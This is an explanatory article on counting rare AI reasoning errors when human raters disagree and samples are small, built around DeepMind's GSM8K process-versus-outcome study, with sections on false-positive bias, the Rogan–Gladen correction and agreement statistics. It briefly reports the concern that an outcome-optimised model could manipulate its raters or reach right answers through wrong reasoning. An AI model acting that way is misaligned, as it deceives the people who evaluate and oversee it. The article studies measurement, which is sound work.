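# Measuring rare errors when human raters disagree and samples are small

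## Why are rare errors judged by people hard to count?

The error rate of an AI system is the share of its outputs that contain a given kind of mistake. Errors are easy to count when a computer can recognise them, but for many of the mistakes that matter to safety, a person has to read the output and decide whether a chatbot's advice was dangerous, or whether a line of reasoning contains a false step. Reading is slow, so researchers usually pay people to judge a few hundred outputs, and those people do not always agree. This hardly matters if a third of the outputs are bad, but if only three or four per cent are, the sample contains just a handful of errors, and careless or debatable judgements can easily outnumber them.

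An experiment from the AI laboratory DeepMind has all of these features, and the paper on it gives enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct much of the counting. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of training a language model to solve school arithmetic problems.

### Process, outcome and the errors in between

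Outcome-based training rewards a model only for its final answer, while process-based training gives it feedback on individual steps. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an outcome reward is 1 if a checker finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise, and a process reward is a sum of scores r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, one for each of the T steps. Outcome rewards are easy to compute wherever a checker exists, but they don't show which step went wrong. Step-by-step feedback takes more work to collect, and a model can learn to exploit it if the scoring is badly specified.

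Uesato and colleagues raised the safety concern that a system optimised only for outcomes could find strategies that people cannot follow, or could raise its score by manipulating the people who assign it. They acknowledged that school arithmetic offers little scope for manipulation. It is still a clean setting for studying a simpler problem, in which a model reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning.

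They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, and reported two measures. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems with a wrong answer, which a program can find by comparing two strings of digits. The trace error rate is the share of correctly answered problems in which at least one reasoning step is wrong. They kept the two measures separate because a simple automated check already catches wrong answers. A maths tutor built on such a model could discard every solution with a wrong answer before a student saw it, but the student would still see solutions with a right answer and a bad explanation.

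Uesato and colleagues give an example in which a model had to work out how much water a leaking boat took in over 80 feet, at two litres for every ten feet. The model wrote that the boat took in 0.2 litres for every ten feet (it should have been every foot), calculated 80 × 0.2 as 1.6, stated that the boat had taken in 1.6 litres, and then gave the correct final answer, 16. The reasoning is clearly wrong. Another example, about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, is less clear-cut. The model correctly reached six masks a day, wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and doubled six to get the right answer for two days. Uesato and colleagues presented this as a trace error because the quoted sentence makes no sense, but the arithmetic is right and a conscientious reader could easily let it pass.

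### Ten models, two hundred solutions each

For each of ten models, the team had people read the model's solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly. A rater saw the problem, the dataset's reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. The instructions defined a major mistake as a step that states something incorrect, or one that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Each solution received two ratings. The raters had passed a screening test made of solutions on which three of the researchers agreed about the first mistake; 21 of 91 candidates got at least three out of four right. The team said it used only one dataset because of the cost of finding such raters.

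All ten models started from the same base model with 70 billion parameters, and each is named for how it was then prompted or trained. "Few-shot" models used a prompt with five worked examples. "SFT" (supervised fine-tuning) models learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K, which makes them process-based. In "final-answer RL", the most outcome-based form of reinforcement learning, the model writes many solutions and trains on ones that reach the right answer. A reward model is a second model that scores solutions. An outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) learned from whether final answers were correct, and a process-supervised one (PRM) learned from human labels on steps. In the last three rows of the table, the reward model also guided the training. At test time, every system wrote 96 solutions to each problem and chose one, either by majority vote over the answers or by using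 the reward model's scores.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Trace error, % (both raters – either rater) | Final-answer error, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot + final-answer RL | Majority vote | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 23.5 |
| SFT + final-answer RL | Majority vote | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) | 20.2 |
| SFT | Majority vote | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 22.3 |
| Few-shot + final-answer RL | ORM | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 |
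| SFT + final-answer RL | ORM | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 14.2 |
| SFT | ORM | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 |
| SFT | PRM | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 14.1 |
| Few-shot + ORM-RL | ORM | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 |
| SFT + ORM-RL | ORM | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 |
| SFT + PRM-RL | PRM | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 |

Uesato and colleagues concluded from these figures that the two kinds of training lead to similar final-answer error, and that low trace error requires either process-based feedback or a reward model that emulates it. They highlighted a fall in trace error from 14.0%, the previous best result, to 3.4%. They warned of "significant noise" in the trace error rates but said the general trends were visible.

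The first number in each trace-error cell is the average over the two ratings. In brackets, the lower number includes only solutions that both raters marked wrong, and the higher number includes solutions that at least one rater marked wrong. If *a* solutions are marked wrong in the first set of ratings, *b* in the second, and *c* in both, then the lower count is *c* and the higher count is *a* + *b* − *c*. Their midpoint is (*a* + *b*)/2, which is the average, so the first number adds no information to the two in brackets.

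Working backwards is instructive. If the row reading 3.5 (0.5–6.5) rests on exactly 200 solutions, both raters marked one of them and at least one rater marked 13. Twelve of the 13 suspect solutions were therefore in dispute. In the row with the lowest trace error of all, 3.4%, the lower figure is zero: there was not one solution in which both raters saw a mistake. (Some of the other percentages, such as 6.9, don't correspond to any whole number out of 200, so the number of solutions behind them must have differed a little from the stated figure.)

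Those brackets describe one batch of solutions counted under two rules. They are not confidence intervals, although papers print confidence intervals in the same place and style. A confidence interval is a range built so that, over many repeated studies, it contains the true value with a stated frequency, usually 95%. It reflects how the result might have differed with another batch of solutions. If the two raters had agreed about everything, the bracket would have shrunk to a single point, even though they had read only 200 solutions. Ten times as many solutions would not narrow it if the raters kept disagreeing at the same rate. The true rate can also lie outside the bracket, because both raters can overlook the same mistake or object to the same harmless line.

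### What can go wrong in the count

An *item* is one model output that raters check for errors, here a solution with a correct final answer. A *flag* is one rater's judgement that an item contains an error. The *true error rate*, written π, is the share of items that really contain an error under the stated definition. The *observed error rate* is the share that researchers count as errors after combining the raters' judgements. Each row of the table gives three observed error rates, from three ways of combining the same flags, but does not give π.

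The gap between the observed rate and π depends partly on two properties of the raters. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the probability that a rater flags an item that contains an error. The *false-positive rate* (f) is the probability that a rater flags an item that contains none; some fields instead report *specificity*, which is 1 − f. A perfect rater has Se = 1 and f = 0. Uesato and colleagues printed five randomly chosen solutions that raters had marked as faulty and said they would count one of them as correct, which suggests that f was above zero. The rater had objected to a blank step before the final answer. This one in five is the share of flags that were mistaken, in a very small sample. It does not estimate f, which is the share of all error-free solutions that were flagged, because there are far more error-free solutions than flagged ones.

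Any such figure has two sources of error, which need different remedies. *Sampling error* is the chance variation that comes from judging only some of the items. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems; a model with a final-answer error rate of 12.7% gets about 1,150 of them right, and the raters read 200 of those solutions. A different 200 might have contained a few more or a few fewer bad solutions. Reading more solutions reduces this variation. *Rater error* is the gap between a rater's judgement and the truth, and it remains however many solutions are read. A rater who objects to blank lines will object to them in all 1,150 solutions, so a larger sample will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

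When errors are rare, a small sample contains few of them, so disagreement over one or two items can noticeably change the measured rate. Suppose one rater judges 200 items and flags seven, a rate of 3.5%. Each flag is worth half a percentage point, so two fewer would give 2.5% and two more would give 4.5%. Averaging over two raters helps somewhat, because 3.5% is then 14 flags among 400 judgements, and four judgements must change to move the rate by a full point. The rate is more fragile under the stricter rule that both raters must flag an item. A rate of 0.5% then rests on a single item, and one rater's change of mind would reduce it to zero. The final-answer error rates in the same table are more stable because they can draw on all 1,319 problems, each worth less than a tenth of a point, and string matching gives the same result every time.

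### Why better models have not solved the problem

As models improve on a fixed task, their errors become rarer, but defects in the measurement do not. By early 2025, the leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked a sample of its questions by hand in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* The share of questions that were badly written or had a wrong answer in the key was larger than the error rates reported for frontier models. Across most of the 15 benchmarks they examined, more than half of the apparent model failures were due to faulty labels, though genuine failures were mixed in with them. Faulty labels were this common even for final answers, which are easy to check.

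Errors in reasoning steps are harder to count, and checking final answers is of limited help. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that errors in individual steps seldom affect the final answers of the reasoning models it covers. Much reinforcement learning still rewards only the final answer. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on GSM8K after a round of fine-tuning. Its accuracy rose from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of solutions whose final answer matched the conclusion of their own reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. Programs can check for such mismatches and recompute the arithmetic without human raters, but they would also pass the face-mask solution, whose sums are all correct.

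For *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, a benchmark of structural mathematics problems published in February 2026, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues collected 2,100 solutions from 14 models. Of the 996 solutions with the right final answer, 66 (6.63%) scored three or less out of ten for their reasoning, and Zheng and colleagues call these lucky guesses. The figure is useful, but it is not a trace error rate. An AI judge marked the steps, and its scores correlated with human scores at 0.64, which is decent but far too low to treat the two as interchangeable. The scoring rule also deducts points for solutions much longer or shorter than a reference, and up to five points for an early first mistake. A five-step solution of ideal length whose only bad step is the first gets eight points for its four good steps, then loses five, so it counts as a lucky guess. With the same mistake in the last step instead,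 it could score well above three.

Human experts also have to decide what counts as an error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 solutions to very hard physics questions, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists labelled about three quarters of the solutions, AI models independently labelled all of them, and the lead author resolved disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (15.6%) contained a false step, so such errors are not rare when the questions are hard enough. They are subtle, though, and the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of those 24 cases, compared with 42 of the 237 solutions overall. Eight of the errors were in an exploratory branch or were repaired before the conclusion, seven were side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't change the requested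 answer. Only two solutions had a substantive failure in the argument for their answer, which gives a rate of 1.3% if only those are counted.

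## How do rater mistakes distort a low error rate?

When errors are rare, wrongly flagging clean items distorts the measured rate more than missing real errors does, because there are far more clean items to misjudge.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

Take N items, of which a share π contain an error. Raters flag a share Se of the πN faulty items, and a share f of the (1 − π)N clean ones. Adding the two groups of flags and dividing by N gives

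observed error rate = Se·π + f·(1 − π)

This holds for a single rater and for any rule that combines several raters, such as a majority vote, as long as Se and f describe the combined verdict.

Suppose 2% of a model's outputs contain an error, and raters catch 90% of the faulty outputs but wrongly flag 3% of the clean ones. Among 1,000 outputs, the raters flag 18 of the 20 faulty ones and about 29 of the 980 clean ones. The observed error rate is therefore 4.7%, more than twice the true rate, and only 38% of the flags point to a real error.

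If the developer then halves the true rate to 1%, the raters flag nine of the ten faulty outputs and about 30 of the 990 clean ones, so the observed rate is 3.9%. The observed rate has fallen by only 18%, despite the 50% fall in errors.

Rearranging the formula makes the reason plain:

observed error rate = f + (Se − f)·π

The false-positive rate sets a floor on the observed error rate, so even a perfect model would score 3%. Each percentage point of true improvement lowers the observed rate by Se − f, here 0.87 of a point. If raters make mistakes at the same rates on two systems, the observed absolute difference between the systems is therefore close to the true one, but the observed ratio may not be. When both rates are close to the floor, "one point fewer errors" is a much safer claim than "half as many errors".

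In the DeepMind experiment, the lowest trace error rate was 3.4%. Raters who flagged 3.4% of clean solutions would have produced that figure from a model with no trace errors. That is an extreme case, and the team's printed examples include genuine mistakes, but there are too few examples to show how often raters flagged clean solutions. The researchers disagreed with one flag out of five, and a 95% confidence interval for one in five runs from under 1% to about 72%, so needless flags could account for almost none of the 3.4% or for most of it. The screening test doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because a pass mark of three in four can't distinguish a rater who flags 1% of clean solutions from one who flags 4%.

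### Why needless flags outweigh missed errors

Subtracting π from the observed rate gives the bias, the amount by which the raters' mistakes shift the result:

bias = f·(1 − π) − (1 − Se)·π

Missed errors can lower the measured error rate by at most the true rate, π, since raters can't miss more errors than there are, but needless flags can raise it by more than π. If the true rate halves, the number of missed errors halves too, while the number of needless flags stays about the same. The two kinds of mistake cancel when π = f / (1 − Se + f), which is 23% for the raters in the example. When the true rate is below that point, the measured rate is too high, and most safety-relevant rates are far below it.

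Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work through the same arithmetic for Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. Pinterest estimates what share of users' views go to content that breaks its rules, and a language model does the labelling. If the true share is 0.1% and the labeller wrongly flags only 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of everything it flags is acceptable. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the measured share comes out 90% too high. Cutting the sensitivity to 0.50 would change that to about 50% too high, so a labeller that misses half of all violations would actually give a *better* estimate of the rate. (Pinterest keeps its real rates confidential; these are illustrations.)

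The company therefore tunes its labelling prompts mainly to keep f low, while requiring a minimum sensitivity. It also treats sudden rises in the measured rate as suspect until someone has checked them. Dobi and colleagues report that the labeller's false positives are mostly borderline cases and seldom harmless content, so an inflated figure still reflects content that users might mind. The same could be true of the face-mask solution in the DeepMind paper. But a team that reports a rate of borderline cases as a rate of errors will overstate the danger.

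### Correcting the rate, and why it seldom works

If Se and f are known, the formula can run backwards. Solving it for π gives

π = (observed − f) / (Se − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it for medical screening tests in 1978. In the example, it gives (0.047 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 2%, the true rate.

The correction depends on f, which has to be estimated. Suppose a team gives its raters 100 outputs that experts have confirmed to be clean, and the raters flag three. The estimate of f is 3%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Using the lower end in the correction gives a true rate of 4.6%, while using the upper end gives a negative result, which in practice means zero. So after correcting an observed rate of 4.7% for rater error, the team can say that the true rate is between 0 and about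 4.6%, before allowing for sampling error in the 4.7%. The corrected rate would have been 4.2% if the raters had flagged one clean output, and below zero if they had flagged five.

Errors in Se matter far less. If the true sensitivity is 0.70 and the team believes it is 0.90, the corrected rate moves only from 2.6% to 2.0%. Dobi and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate when the three inputs come from separate samples:

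variance ≈ [Var(observed) + π²·Var(Se) + (1 − π)²·Var(f)] / (Se − f)²

At a true rate of 2%, the weight on uncertainty about Se is 0.0004 and the weight on uncertainty about f is 0.96. A team correcting a low rate should therefore put its checking effort into clean items. Estimating an f of 3% to within half a percentage point either way takes about 4,500 confirmed clean items, more than 20 times the 200 solutions that DeepMind's raters read for each model.

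Those items also have to resemble the ones in the study. Raters may approve human-written reference solutions more readily than a model's clumsy but correct working, so estimating f from reference solutions could make it too low. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing their checking sample from the same stream as the items they are measuring, with the same sampling method. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and monitors f separately. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the observed rate. For an observed rate of 3.4%, that would be about one wrongly flagged solution in every 300 clean ones.

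### When raters treat two systems differently

Everything so far assumes that Se and f are the same for both systems being compared. If so, rater mistakes shrink a true difference but can't create or reverse one, unless f exceeds Se. This is reassuring for anyone who only wants to know which training method is better, but researchers often rely on the assumption without checking it.

Take two systems, A and B, each with its own Se and f. Since the observed rate is the true rate plus the bias, subtracting one system from the other gives

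observed difference − true difference = bias of A − bias of B

Suppose systems A and B both have a true error rate of 2%, and raters catch 90% of the errors in each. Raters wrongly flag 3% of A's clean outputs but only 1% of B's, perhaps because B's outputs are tidier. The observed rates are then 4.7% and 2.8%, so B's error rate appears 41% lower than A's even though the true rates are equal. Even if B's true rate were 3%, its observed rate would be 3.7%, and it would still look better than A.

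*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) applies this identity to an experiment on AI models under conversational pressure. Six models answered questions about 180 invented films, cities and scientists under six prompt conditions. Some conditions included a follow-up request to reconsider, and others included a follow-up insistence that the thing existed. An automatic scorer labelled whether each response made an unsupported claim. Crayton then compared these labels with reference labels from a separate language model.

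The scorer looked excellent on a balanced sample of 288 responses, with an F1 of 0.916. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right. But the scorer's false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% in one condition (one of 38 clean responses) to 33.3% in another (seven of 21). Chance could explain this spread because each condition had so few clean responses, and a test of whether all six rates were equal gave p = 0.105. Although the sample was large enough to validate the scorer overall, it was too small to show whether the false-positive rate differed between conditions.

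In a more direct check, the reference model labelled the same responses as the scorer for 300 pairs of a model and a question. Based on the scorer's labels, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. The difference was only 2.3 points (interval −3.2 to 7.8) with the reference labels. The scorer had therefore overstated the effect by 7.0 points (1.3 to 12.8), which chance doesn't easily explain. Two other comparisons kept their direction under the reference labels. For one of them, Crayton also tried the Rogan–Gladen correction separately for each condition, with 48 checked responses in each, and got a difference of 3.2 points (−14.6 to 19.7).

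All the raters in this experiment were language models. It shows that the gap between one automatic judge and another varied by condition. A second reference model gave the same 2.3 points, but neither figure was checked against human labels. The identity doesn't depend on who does the rating.

DeepMind's raters could have treated its systems unequally. If one kind of training produces more of the blank steps that one rater objected to, its trace error rate will rise even if the reasoning is no worse. Models trained to imitate human-written solutions may also produce solutions that look more like the reference solution each rater had on screen. The ORM-RL model that started from few-shot prompting had a trace error rate of 5.5%, and the one that started from imitation had a rate of 3.4%. A two-point difference in f would be enough to produce that gap, but it would fall far short of producing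 the gap between 12.4% and 3.7% for the corresponding pair with final-answer RL and ORM selection.

### Rare errors change the raters

Psychologists have known for decades that a rater's Se and f vary, although the formula treats them as fixed. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even when each instance is equally visible. This is the *low-prevalence effect*, and much of the research on it concerns airport security and cancer screening.

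Signal detection theory gives a way to describe what changes. A rater gathers some amount of evidence that an item is faulty and flags it if the evidence passes a threshold, the *criterion*. How well the rater can tell faulty from clean items is a separate quantity, d′ ("d-prime"). Both come from the two rates already in use:

d′ = z(Se) − z(f)

criterion = −[z(Se) + z(f)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A more cautious rater has a higher criterion and flags less of everything, so Se and f fall together while d′ stays where it was.

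People become more cautious about reporting a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target among distractors. Each compared a condition with rare targets to one in which about half the displays had a target. With rare targets, the criterion shifted by g = −1.80, or about 1.8 standard deviations toward caution, with no reliable change in d′. The shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right.

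The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Less precise studies reported larger shifts, a pattern that appears when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a more likely explanation. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons for lack of data. A true average well below 1.80 wouldn't be surprising, but an implausible number of studies would have to be missing for the average to fall to zero. Most of the rare-target conditions had a prevalence of 2–5%, the same range as the better trace error rates.

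Raters can become cautious even without feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. The students got no feedback in the main part, but they knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous. On average they missed 51.1% of those. A majority vote of seven people raised the miss rate, because most individual judgements of the cancerous cells were wrong and voting amplifies the majority's judgement. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, found that medical professionals given feedback shifted in the same direction as novices, but by less.

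Without feedback, raters can drift the other way. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one by one, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rarer, people's concept of blue widened, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when they were told in advance that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they were instructed and paid to be consistent.

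In one of their studies, participants acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals of about 25 words each. The share of clearly unethical proposals began at a third and fell to about 4% for half the participants. Those participants became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while the others did not change. Safety raters are in a worryingly similar position when the model they rate keeps improving.

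The table shows how such drift would affect the measured rate when the true error rate is again halved. The raters start with Se = 0.90 and f = 0.03, as before. Only their criterion shifts, while d′ stays constant. The sizes of the shifts are invented for illustration.

| What happens to the raters as errors become rarer | Se and f afterwards | Observed rate before | Observed rate after | Apparent change |
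|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 and 0.03 | 4.7% | 3.9% | −18% |
| They become more cautious | 0.80 and 0.01 | 4.7% | 1.8% | −62% |
| Their concept of an error widens | 0.92 and 0.04 | 4.7% | 4.9% | +3% |

When the true error rate halves, the measured rate can fall by much more than half or not at all, even if raters are as good at telling errors from non-errors as before.

### Pictures and text

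The evidence doesn't firmly show which of these drifts to expect when people are paid to read AI outputs. All the studies of missed targets described above used pictures. Part of the low-prevalence effect in visual search comes from people stopping the search before they have found the target. A rater reading a five-line arithmetic solution has nothing to search through, though one reading a 40-step proof might well start to skim.

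Whether people become cautious or widen the concept seems to depend on several conditions. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) compared the two effects and found that feedback makes people cautious with the same kind of stimuli that otherwise lead them to widen the concept. A review of earlier work in the 2025 paper on blood cells found that people also become cautious without feedback if they know the target is rare, and that concepts widen most reliably when nobody has told people the base rate and the category has no clear standard. Judging whether a proposal is unethical lacks the kind of clear standard that exists for judging whether a letter is a T.

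By that account, raters are most likely to widen a category when it is vague, such as "harmful" or "misleading", and they have no answer key. Raters who check arithmetic, or who know that they are reading the work of a very good model, would tend to miss errors. These predictions are extrapolations, and the widening effect is less dependable than the tendency to miss errors. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, gave images of skin lesions to 803 people through a labelling app. When cancers were rare, people who received feedback became clearly more reluctant to call a lesion cancerous. Without feedback, the shift towards calling more lesions cancerous was too small to distinguish from chance. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports widening in judgements of what counts as a mental illness, with small effects. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced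 Concept Change* (2025), point to experiments in which widening appeared in judgements of women's bodies but not of men's, which is hard to reconcile with a universal mechanism.

### Blinding, mixing and planted errors

A team can partly protect against rater mistakes by hiding which system wrote each output, so that raters don't hold a suspect system to a stricter standard. Raters can still see the style, so one who dislikes blank steps will penalise the system that writes them.

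Mixing the outputs of all systems in one queue, in random order, makes any drift in the raters' criterion affect all systems alike. If raters read a batch from a weak system with 12% errors and then a batch from a strong one with 3%, they may well apply a different criterion to each, and the two rates will differ partly for that reason. One batch can also affect how raters judge the next. In Wolfe's data, people who had just finished a block of 80 images with few cancers, and had received feedback, were more cautious in the next block whatever it contained, and the effect was as strong in the second half of that block as in the first. The drawback of a mixed queue is that each system's rate depends partly on which other systems are in it, so rates from different studies' queues aren't directly comparable. A team that tracks a model over several versions can put some outputs from the old version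 into each new queue and check whether raters still judge them as they did before.

Teams can also plant items whose status they already know. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for rare letters and mixed extra displays containing known targets in with the real ones. In their last experiment, detection of the real targets rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, with hardly any false alarms. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common, and feedback on the planted displays helped but wasn't essential. Detection improved mainly for targets that resembled the planted ones. It rose by about eight points for the letter that appeared in most of the planted displays, while the three-point rise for the other letter could have been due to chance. If the same holds for text, planting arithmetic slips would help raters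 catch other arithmetic slips but do little to help them catch sentences that make no sense.

Planted errors can also raise f, and false alarms do more harm than misses when errors are rare. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on the same labelling app, keeping the share of cancerous cells among the unlabelled images at 20%. When they raised the share from 20% to 50% among the images with known answers, on which people got feedback, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. That is probably a good trade for a hospital, but it may be a bad one for estimating a rate. At a true error rate of 2%, the cautious raters in the table would report 2.6% and the original, more vigilant raters 4.7%, even though the cautious raters miss twice as many errors.

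The team can also use planted items to measure Se and f during the rating itself, so that it can at least see how far rater mistakes could have moved its result. Keeping raters alert takes plenty of planted errors, but measuring f takes a great many known clean items, which make errors seem even rarer to the raters.

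## What does rater agreement tell us when errors are rare?

Measuring sensitivity and false-positive rates requires items whose true status the team already knows, and most teams have few of those. An easier check is to have two people rate the same items and report how often they agree. Uesato and colleagues did this for the ten models they compared. Their raters agreed on 87% of the solutions, but Cohen's kappa, the most widely used measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.34. The two figures differ so much because errors were rare.

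### Four measures of agreement

The counts below, scaled to 200 solutions, reproduce both figures. They are a reconstruction, and they assume that the two raters flag equally often.

| | Rater 2 flags | Rater 2 doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 flags | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| Rater 1 doesn't flag | 13 | 165 | 178 |
| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

Write N for the number of items, *a* and *b* for the numbers that each rater flags, *c* for the number that both flag and *d* for the number that neither flags. *Percentage agreement* is the share of items on which the raters give the same label:

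Pₒ = (c + d) / N = (9 + 165) / 200 = 87%

*Cohen's kappa* compares this with the agreement expected from two raters who flag at the same rates as the real ones, p₁ = a/N and p₂ = b/N, but whose flags are unrelated:

Pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Here the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.11 × 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.89, or about 0.804. The observed agreement is 0.870, so kappa is (0.870 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.34.

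*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement, and it also works with more than two raters or with missing ratings. For two raters and a yes/no label,

α = 1 − (1 − Pₒ) / Dₑ, where Dₑ = n₁n₀ / [N(2N − 1)]

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of flags and non-flags among all 2N judgements, and Dₑ is the probability that two of those judgements drawn at random differ. The table gives α = 0.34. Alpha is close to kappa when two raters flag about equally often.

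*AC1*, which Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed as a replacement for kappa, has the same form with a different chance term. With p as the average of p₁ and p₂,

AC1 = (Pₒ − 2p(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p(1 − p))

For the same 200 solutions, AC1 is 0.84.

### Most of the 87% comes free

Two raters who each flagged a random 11% of solutions without reading them would agree about 80% of the time, nearly always because neither had flagged the solution. The real raters got about a third of the way from there to perfect agreement, a fraction known as kappa. The trace error rates the team published for its ten models suggest a lower kappa. On average, 2.4% of solutions were flagged by both raters and 13.6% by at least one, which gives 89% agreement and a kappa of about 0.24. The two calculations don't quite match, but kappa is low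 in both.

The same team reported much higher agreement, 92% with a kappa of 0.915, on the solutions it used to train its process-supervised reward model. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong final answer often contains a clear mistake, whereas it can be hard to say whether a step is wrong when the final answer is right. They also note that the training figure is biased slightly upward, because they had used the same solutions to remove raters who often disagreed with others.

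The gap also arises because the two kappas measured agreement on different tasks. On the training set, raters picked the first wrong step in a solution. Solutions have several steps, so chance agreement was low, at very roughly 6%. In the evaluation, raters gave a yes/no label that was nearly always "no". If they had also agreed 92% of the time, with chance agreement still at 80%, their kappa would have been only 0.59. So a good part of the fall from 0.915 to 0.34 comes from the change of task and the rarity of flags.

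### Is kappa's fall a paradox?

In *High agreement but low kappa* (1990), Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described how raters in medical research can agree often and still have a low kappa, which they called a paradox. Gwet objects that kappa can change even when the raters' accuracy doesn't. In his example, each rater's sensitivity equals their specificity and the raters' mistakes are unrelated. Their percentage agreement stays the same however common the trait is, but their kappa falls toward zero as the trait becomes rarer.

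Gwet attributes kappa's low values for rare errors to the way it corrects for chance agreement. In his model, a rater either knows the right label or flips a fair coin, and only coin flips produce chance agreement. Coin flips would make about half the labels positive, so he infers that raters guessed little when nearly all the labels are the same. His correction for chance therefore shrinks as positive labels become rarer, while kappa's grows.

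Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that kappa should fall when nearly every label is the same, because high agreement is then easy to get. In their example, with the labels swapped so that errors are rare, two raters each flag ten items out of 100 and never the same one. They agree on 80 items, the lowest number possible at that flag rate. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. AC1 can also be close to 1 when the two sets of labels are unrelated. If two people each flagged a random 5% of items, they would have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.90.

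The next table covers the raters from the earlier example, who catch 90% of faulty items and wrongly flag 3% of clean ones. We assume that their mistakes are unrelated.

| True error rate | Percentage agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 97% |
| 10% | 93% | 0.66 | 0.91 | 77% |
| 2% | 94% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 38% |

Gwet is right that kappa doesn't measure the raters' skill alone, and it makes little sense to compare kappas from samples with very different error rates. But a team that counts rare errors depends on its flags, and as the flags get worse down the table, kappa falls while AC1 and percentage agreement rise.

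For the DeepMind model with the lowest trace error rate (3.4%), an extreme case, the two sets of ratings agree on 93% of solutions and give an AC1 of 0.93, although no solution was flagged by both raters. Kappa is about −0.04. Gwet's own leading example is similar. Two raters both put 118 of 125 people in the common category and disagree about the other seven, so they never agree on a case of the rare one. Gwet expects such raters to be highly reliable, and AC1 is 0.94. That may be reasonable if the common category is what matters, but it doesn't help someone who wants to count cases in the rare category.

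Verbal labels make the confusion worse. On a popular scale by Landis and Koch, a kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and one above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch designed the scale for kappa, and *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that they acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary. Vach and Gerke advise against applying the scale to AC1. Doing so would change the label for DeepMind's raters from "fair" to "almost perfect" based on the same judgements.

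### Agreement on flags and on non-flags

A simpler way out is to stop squeezing the table into one number. Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed two separate indexes in a companion paper, and de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, recommended them to doctors:

agreement on flags = 2c / (a + b)

agreement on non-flags = 2d / (2N − a − b)

For the 200 solutions, agreement on flags is 18/44, or 41%, and agreement on non-flags is 330/356, or 93%. So if one of DeepMind's raters flagged a solution, there was a 41% chance that the other had flagged it too. Readers can understand this figure without knowing about chance correction, and the large number of clean items doesn't inflate it. But agreement on flags still depends on how common errors are. For the raters in the table above, it falls from 87% when the true error rate is 50% to 36% when the rate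 is 2%.

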